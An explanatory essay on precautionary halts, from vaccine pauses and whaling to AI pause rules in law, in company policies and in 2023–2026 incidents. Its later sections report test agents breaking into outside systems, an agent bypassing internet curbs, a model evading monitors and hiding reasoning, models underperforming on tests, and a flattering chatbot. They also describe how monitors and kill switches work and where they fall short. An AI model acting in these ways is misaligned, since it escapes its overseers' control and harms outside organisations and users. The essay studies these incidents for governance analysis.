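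The vaccine did cause the clots, so the pause was not a false alarm. The decision to resume did not last. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose the other vaccines where possible, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted this one to adults who could not or would not take another. The agency had confirmed 60 cases by then, nine of them fatal. The risk was still only about three in a million doses, but other vaccines were now plentiful, so people lost little by doing without this one.

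### Do temporary halts end?

The vaccine pause ended quickly because new information came in daily and the officials who had ordered it wanted to resume vaccinations. Other temporary halts have lasted for decades.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted by 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and then consider other limits. Scientists designed a cautious formula that would allow no catch from any stock below 54% of its original size, and the commission accepted it in 1994. But its members never agreed on the inspection rules to accompany the formula, and the moratorium is still in force.

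The halt on commercial whaling has lasted mainly because changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the members can keep it in place. Many members now oppose whaling on moral grounds, regardless of how many whales there are, whereas supporters of the halt in 1982 cited scientific uncertainty. In 1993 the chair of the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because governments had ignored the committee's unanimous advice on the formula for setting catch limits.

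The halt may have been needless for some stocks. The commission's scientists estimate the number of Antarctic minke whales at around half a million, and the formula might well allow some hunting of them. But earlier catch limits had failed badly. Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them, which came to light only in the 1990s. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a quota, because any meat from a banned hunt is evidence of a violation. However, Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

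Trade law has a rule meant to prevent this kind of drift. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may provisionally restrict imports when there is too little scientific evidence to assess a risk. It must seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The agreement sets no fixed period. In a 1999 case about Japanese tests on imported fruit, the WTO's appeal judges said that the period depends on the circumstances, including how hard the information is to get. Japan had kept its rule for about four years after the agreement took effect, which they ruled too long because the information was fairly easy to collect.

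The rule did not cover one of the best-known halts, the European freeze on genetically modified crops. After October 1998 the EU stopped approving new ones. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling these products and tracing them through the food chain. Nobody adopted a formal ban, and applications stayed in the queue. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003.

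In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel found that the EU's undeclared freeze on approving genetically modified crops had existed and had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedures, including those for 24 of the 27 products it examined individually. It reasoned that uncertain or changing science does not by itself justify delaying a decision, because a regulator can refuse an application or approve it with conditions. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also treated the freeze as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a health measure, so the duty to review provisional health measures did not apply. An undeclared halt may therefore never be reviewed, and has to be challenged under a separate rule against delay.

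Six countries had also imposed nine bans on particular crops that the EU had already approved. They argued that the bans were provisional, but the panel rejected all nine. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, so there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and Article 5.7 did not apply.

The freeze had ended in May 2004, more than two years before the ruling, when the EU approved a type of sweet maize for import. The labelling and tracing rules had just come into effect, which met the condition the five governments set in 1999. That is the clearest difference from whaling, where no finding about whales would end the halt without a vote. But farmers gained much less than importers. The EU has since approved dozens of modified crops as food and feed, but only one more for planting, a potato in 2010, and judges annulled that approval three years later.

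A halt is more likely to end if it expires unless someone renews it. Under the International Seabed Authority's exploration rules, temporary emergency measures by its Secretary-General last no longer than 90 days, or until the Council decides what to do. But an operator can wait out an expiry date and has little reason to help with the research. The WTO rule avoids this problem by requiring a review without fixing its result, but it leaves the research to the government that imposed the halt, which may be in no hurry.

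### The harm that did not happen

All of this evidence has the same gap, because no damage appears after a halt whether or not the halt was needed. The better a halt works, the easier it is to call unnecessary. People eventually see the damage if a regulator allows a dangerous activity. Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms includes ozone depletion, which scientists could confirm was real partly because some of the damage had already occurred.

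This makes misses easier to count than false alarms, which probably makes precaution look better than it is. But the benefits of successful halts are just as hard to see, which makes it look worse. The harm halts do can be hidden too. The victims of a reactor accident would be known by name, but Neidell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that deaths from higher electricity prices go largely unnoticed, because nobody can say which of the people who died in a cold winter would have lived if power had been cheaper.

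Researchers usually identify a false alarm because the precaution was incomplete. People kept eating saccharin despite the warning label, while scientists found that it caused cancer in rats through a process that does not seem to matter in humans. The 1976 flu did not spread even among the four-fifths of Americans who were never vaccinated against it. Norway's hunting shows that one stock of minke whales can withstand a limited catch, which researchers could not have learned if every country had observed the whaling moratorium.

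Regulators could halt an activity in some places before others and compare the results. The Japanese estimate was possible only because prices rose more in some regions than in others. A fisheries agency could close a randomly chosen half of a set of similar fishing grounds and learn a good deal within a few years. This method works for damage that is local and naturally reversible, but not for a danger that could spread from a single site. It also cannot help with a one-off decision, such as whether to pause the training of an AI model, because there is no second case to compare.

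## What AI laws and company policies require before a pause

Lawmakers and companies have had to write rules for pausing AI without a second case for comparison, and the rules vary widely. Some apply only after someone has died, while at least one applies when an alarm has gone off and nobody can show within half an hour that it was false.

Many of the legal rules only require a company to report something. In AI law, a duty to report often takes stronger evidence to trigger than a duty to halt, even though reporting is a much smaller burden.

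### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and for the general-purpose models on which many systems run. Under both sets of rules, companies must report "serious incidents". The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

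- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are events that have already happened, so this is a harm trigger. A laboratory test showing that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would not count as a serious incident. Drug regulators, by contrast, collect reports of suspected side effects before anyone knows whether the medicine caused them.

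According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, companies must report incidents with high-risk systems under Article 73, while makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the Commission's AI Office under Article 55. After an Article 73 report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act. A report can therefore lead to a halt, but only after harm has occurred.

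Officials can also act without a report. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A plausible risk is probably enough to require an evaluation. But the authority can demand a correction, withdrawal or recall only if the evaluation finds that the system does not comply with the Act. The company then has at most 15 working days to act. If it does not, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system.

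This procedure alone would let a dangerous system stay on the market if it complied with every rule. Under *Article 82*, however, the operator of a high-risk system must remove the risk even if the system is compliant.

For general-purpose models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission itself, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a company to comply with its duties, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking for safeguards, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects, so risk can trigger this request before anyone has been harmed. However, "substantiated" seems to require more evidence than the minimum that the EU court accepted in *Pfizer*.

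That condition applies only to safeguards. Oddly, a literal reading would therefore require the Commission to have more evidence to ask for an extra filter than to ask for a recall. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU measures must be proportionate and a recall based on weak evidence would rarely be "necessary". Still, a company facing a recall could dispute what the Commission must show, and the text does not settle the question.

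The larger gap is before release, when some of the danger arises. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release. On that wording, Article 93 offers little basis for halting a training run, or an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident, all of which require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

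A developer that discovers a theft may therefore not have to report it under this heading until someone gets hurt, whereas the theft alone would be enough under the scheme that Gomez and colleagues tested.

A fourth kind is closer to a risk trigger. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". No one has to be injured, but "demonstrates" still sets a fairly demanding standard. Developers have 15 days to report any of these incidents, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

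California's SB 53 does not let state officials stop a model. The summary in the legislation database AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025), lists safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports, incident reporting and civil penalties, but no power to halt a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 only required developers to disclose whether they had that ability.

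SB 53 gives legal force to companies' own promises. A developer that violates its published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). If the framework promises a pause, failing to pause might be a violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

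Penalties also come late. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The best known of them, the Hugging Face break-in, had happened four months earlier.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act included a stopping rule, which prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Much like Rio Principle 15, the rule was triggered by a risk of severe harm, so it would have applied before any damage. The amended law removes the prohibition, along with a duty to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

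The original reporting duty was also broader. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a safety incident under that version as an event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, which would include some near misses. The final law instead uses California's terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

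When New York lawmakers removed the prohibition on releasing AI models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, they left the state with no rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market. There was a case for removing it, because "unreasonable" has no agreed meaning for AI risks and a developer would have learned whether its judgement was acceptable only when the state sued. But lawmakers could instead have defined the term or named someone to decide in advance.

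### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes the power to block a dangerous model but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

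If a regulator has to block a model, the developer can release it unless the regulator finds a reason to stop it, whereas an approval requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer then can't release the model while a question about it remains unanswered, just as cockle dredgers were kept out of the Wadden Sea. How heavy that burden would be depends on the standard for approval, since a regulator that accepted the developer's own tests might approve everything.

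### What the companies have promised

Company policies mostly use capability thresholds, so they can apply before any harm occurs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

In the best-known promise of this kind, Anthropic said in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, that it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The pause did not require that an accident had happened or was likely. In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It now says it will delay development if it judges both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The second condition resembles an ordinary risk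 trigger, but the first is unrelated to how dangerous the model is, so a company in second place could find a grave risk and continue development.

As of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set alert thresholds below the level at which the company would consider a capability dangerous, so that a model should trigger an alert before reaching that level. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the next step, in which company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. An alert takes little evidence to trigger, but it guarantees only this review. The response plan may put deployment or development on hold, but does not have to.

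OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a High model before deploying it, and a Critical model also needs safeguards that do this during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

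In August 2026 OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Rewriting it now is awkward because a threshold set in advance is most useful when a model reaches it. But the rewrite could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI has already added several safeguards that the existing framework did not require.

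### When a company cannot rule out danger

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to satisfy Californian and European law, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also states that when test results were unclear, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold if it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

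Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it could complete half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and tests it on 50 of them. A model exactly at the threshold would complete 25 on average, but luck could move the score several tasks either way. The company wants no more than a 5% chance of being misled.

- To prove that the model is over the threshold, testers need a score of at least 32.
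- To rule that out, they need a score of 18 or less.

A score from 19 to 31 proves neither danger nor safety, so the outcome depends on which of the two has to be proved. A model that completes 25 tasks is treated as safe under a rule that requires proof of danger, but as dangerous under a rule that requires proof of safety. ICES makes the same kind of choice when it asks whether a fish stock is surely above the danger level rather than surely below it.

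The standard of proof also changes what the company gains from better evidence. Increasing the test from 50 tasks to 200 narrows the undecided range from 38–62% to 44–56%. A company that must rule out danger has a reason to pay for the longer test, because the results might let it do so.

Adding more tasks doesn't help if the test is misleading. A model may perform below its ability when it detects a test, and a customer may later get better performance from the model than the testers did. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

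The burden of proof shifts only partly, though. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability must add safeguards, but it can then release the model without ruling out harm, as long as it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The same company runs the test, interprets the results and decides what risk is acceptable, so its staff have to convince their own colleagues. OpenAI's sentence describes what it has done in the past as an example of caution, which is not quite a promise to do so every time.

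### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

The changes of August 2026 apply the same idea to a run in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that track a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

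This rule is about as far from a harm trigger as a stopping rule can be while still requiring some evidence. In drug regulation, a safety signal only justifies checking for a problem, but here it leads to a halt unless the check rules out a problem in time. Under the break-even formula, such a low threshold makes sense because pausing one run for a few hours causes little disruption.

The rule covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success) and evaluations, when they involve tools and the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the monitoring also covers all other use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

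The rule has two weak points. First, it applies only after the monitors raise an alarm, so it does not shift the burden of proof for any misbehaviour they miss. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its goals. Second, OpenAI's published description leaves out what staff must show before restarting a run.

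Software can also do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and its teams then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November the company introduced Control Room, a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In the worst case, a model could keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, with nearly all of that time spent before anyone gives the order.

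日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Like the presence of a right whale on a fishing ground, reaching the internet is a good trigger because it is easy to establish and nobody has to work out what would have happened next.

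OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of the alerts were false, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is set at the right level. If staff clear almost every alert within ten minutes, the monitors may be too sensitive, or staff may have learned to clear alerts without checking them properly.

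### Safety cases

Control Room also enforces a stricter requirement that every research job in which a model acts as an agent be linked to an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

AI developers usually argue that a model is unable to do the harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if the model tried, or that the model is unlikely to try. Inability gets harder to argue as models improve, and OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on the argument that a model is unlikely to try, so during training it depends heavily on controls.

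Under a safety case, work cannot start until someone has argued successfully that it is safe, so halting it doesn't depend on anyone raising an alarm. Control Room applies the same principle at a technical level by refusing every request for model output if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

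How much protection a safety case offers depends on how good its arguments are. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI also approves its own cases, whereas a nuclear operator has to persuade an outside regulator. In November it agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its models and safety systems. They will publish assessments but will have no veto.

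### The triggers side by side

The table runs roughly from rules that need proven harm to rules that need no sign of danger at all.

| Rule | What sets it off | What follows | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incidents | Death, serious damage or a breach of rights | Report | Harm has occurred |
| SB 53, first three kinds of incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm | Report | Harm has occurred |
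| SB 53, deception by a model | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Report | Demonstrated risk |
| EU Article 79 | System breaks the Act's rules | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Proof of a breach, not of harm |
| EU Article 93, safeguards | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Request for safeguards | Well-supported risk |
| RAISE Act, original version (removed) | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No deployment | Plausible risk |
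| Anthropic, 2026 | Significant risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic leads | Delay | Plausible risk, plus a condition about rivals |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Model reaches an alert threshold | Response plan, perhaps a hold | Early warning of a capability |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Company finds the capability or cannot rule it out | No release, or safeguards during development | Plausible risk |
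| OpenAI, 30-minute rule | Alert that staff cannot clear | Pause of the activity | Unresolved safety signal |
| OpenAI, safety cases | No approved argument for safety | Job cannot run | None |

American laws appear only in the upper rows of the table, except for a provision that New York removed, and they lead only to reports. Only company policies would stop work when the evidence is weak, and companies can rewrite them. A rule's position in the table doesn't show how binding it is.

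### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure that. In December 2025 they assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion, quoted the relevant text and explained each score.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Higher scores were possible, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

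All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is how much risk they would accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Negotiators have the same problem with "serious harm" to the seabed. If a company hasn't defined its tolerance, it can always conclude that a model falls within it, and nobody outside the company can show otherwise.

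Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, and it was often unclear who had the final say. These frameworks permit a halt but do not require one, which adds very little because a company can already pause its own work whenever it likes. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

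Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. Some of them had helped design the risk management framework the criteria are based on. The study predates Anthropic's revision of February 2026 and OpenAI's changes later that year, so the ranking may no longer hold. A low score doesn't show that a company is careless. A company with vague rules may still pause when it is worried, though outsiders can't predict whether it will.

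### The fear of pausing alone

Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. A company that promised in 2023 to stop at a particular test score might now have to stop because of a test that is no longer meaningful. But companies want discretion mainly because of competition. If a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one may take the lead, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

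Anthropic gave this reason for its change in February 2026, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

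The worry is reasonable. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In the break-even formula, a pause that prevents only a share *s* of the possible loss is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/(*sL*)

In the earlier example, the break-even probability was 1%. If rivals would soon create nine-tenths of the danger anyway, *s* is 0.1 and the break-even probability rises to 10%. The cost of the halt, *C*, may also be higher, since a company that falls behind can lose customers permanently.

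But *s* depends on where the danger comes from. If anyone with a sufficiently capable model could launch devastating cyberattacks, one company's pause may only delay them by a few months. If the danger is that a particular model will break out during a training run, stopping that run prevents all of it, whatever rivals do. Competition is therefore a fair reason not to promise a long, unilateral halt to development, but a poor reason to be vague about when to stop an unsafe run. OpenAI has become more specific about when it would stop such a run.

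Critics also argue that the exceptions reinforce each other. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively when several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. If a company releases a model because it adds little danger beyond a rival's similar model, that release makes the next company's model look harmless by the same comparison. This could continue until all of them have reached a level of risk that none would have accepted at the start, while each can still think of itself as more careful than the rest.

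In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI said that it had paused even though this hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

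It also needs a way to measure capability that works for every company. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its own figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them. A rival deciding whether to stop at the same level would have to trust OpenAI's account of where that level was.

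## What happened when AI safety signals came, 2023 to 2026

The written rules leave companies so much discretion that their past responses to warnings are a better guide than the rules to what they will do next. About ten cases are now well documented. Governments ordered the halt in two early ones, and developers decided what to do in all the others.

### Driverless cars in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

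The car's video left little doubt about what had happened, so the dispute was over who had seen the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had heard about the dragging from another agency. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging.

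On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. Its regulations allow an immediate suspension when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, so it did not have to wait for an injury. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, but it suspended the permits only after the October crash. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which would have been a ground for suspension by itself.

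The DMV set no end date for the halt, and Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, attributed the decision to growing competition and the cost of expanding. Cruise was already losing a great deal of money before the crash, so the halt can have caused only part of its losses.

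### Meta's training data in Brazil

In June 2024 a new privacy policy allowed Meta to train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, concluded after a preliminary review that Meta probably lacked a valid legal basis, had told users too little and made it too hard for them to object. It also worried about children, because Human Rights Watch had just reported that a widely used set of AI training images contained photos of Brazilian children. The ANPD had good evidence about Meta's practices but had not shown that they had harmed anyone.

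On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using the data for training and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The legal test was an imminent risk of serious damage to users' fundamental rights that would be irreparable or hard to repair. Brazilian law lets an agency act on an imminent risk before hearing the other side. The US Supreme Court's test in *Winter* also refers to irreparable harm, but requires the harm to be likely.

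Irreversibility was a good reason to act early in this case. Nobody has a reliable way to remove one person's photos from a model already trained on them, but Meta could always train its model two months later.

The halt lasted 59 days. The ANPD lifted it on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave under-18s' accounts out of the training until the inquiry ended. Meta could meet these conditions without first settling whether the training was harmful. Meta had meanwhile withdrawn some of its AI tools from Brazil, so the order also disadvantaged users.

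### A flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

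Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard test results looked fine, the users who tried the new version liked it, and none of the tests that could hold up a launch measured flattery. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The complaints after launch strongly indicated that the model flattered people, but they were weak evidence that anyone had been harmed. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, so the update was fully live for about three days.

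In early May OpenAI said that it would let qualitative warnings, such as testers' impressions, block future launches even when the measurements looked good. A tester's unease is very weak evidence for holding up a product with hundreds of millions of users, but waiting a week does little harm because the old model still works while the company investigates.

### A danger that Anthropic could not rule out

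A month later Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people using the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, though the groups were small. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and no harm had occurred.

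Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 instead of halting, and applied the stricter safeguards it had designed for models above the threshold. These included filters that block help with such weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

A prototype of the safeguards' filters, which Anthropic's researchers had described that January, increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. But because Anthropic had built the safeguards in advance, it could act on an unresolved doubt without delaying the release. A company that starts building them when the doubt arises has to either delay the release or go ahead without them despite the possible risk.

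### OpenAI's two-week pause

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to the first of that year's training pauses.

OpenAI had missed earlier signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June, but the people on call decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an OpenAI team had seen some of the same behaviour. OpenAI wrote in August that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

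By late July the evidence was conclusive and the harm had happened. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, but continued work on customer products.

The halt ended in stages, as each kind of work met new security standards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale training resumed first and the largest run restarted on 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

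OpenAI has been inconsistent about the cause. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, and also cited early evidence about its next model, Astra. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that two weeks later a spokesperson said "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The order of events supports the spokesperson's account, because the first restrictions came before the evidence about Astra.

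### Slowing Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion. On 18 August it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and it did not write that Astra "meets" the threshold until 1 September. Some news reports in August treated the rating as settled, though OpenAI had not yet claimed that.

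OpenAI paused the internal work on its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, although Astra had not harmed anyone and had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made the decision itself and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

The slowdown ended with Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

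OpenAI's suspicion about the capability turned out to be right. If OpenAI had demanded proof, work could have continued without the stricter controls for the 25 days it took to reach a firm conclusion. Nobody knows whether that work would have caused damage.

The evidence for ending the slowdown was mixed. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, with OpenAI's usual safeguards removed, Sol went after targets outside its task in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on those monitors. The model it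 released might therefore be harder to catch than Sol if it misbehaved.

### The September pause

The next signal came on 20 September, 17 days after the release, when an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI knew exactly what the agent had done and reported no damage. It called the episode "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

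But OpenAI had approved the training partly on the assumption, now false, that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed without internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI abandoned the model involved.

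The results of the company's security tests make such a broad halt look less excessive. After the July break-in, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging. AI agents it used to test these connections found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

The first stop was slow, though. OpenAI's monitor caught the agent, but the run did not shut down automatically as it should have. There was also confusion about whether to stop it, and a low threshold is of little use if the people on duty are unsure whether to act on it. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only a month earlier.

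### GPT-6.1 Astra

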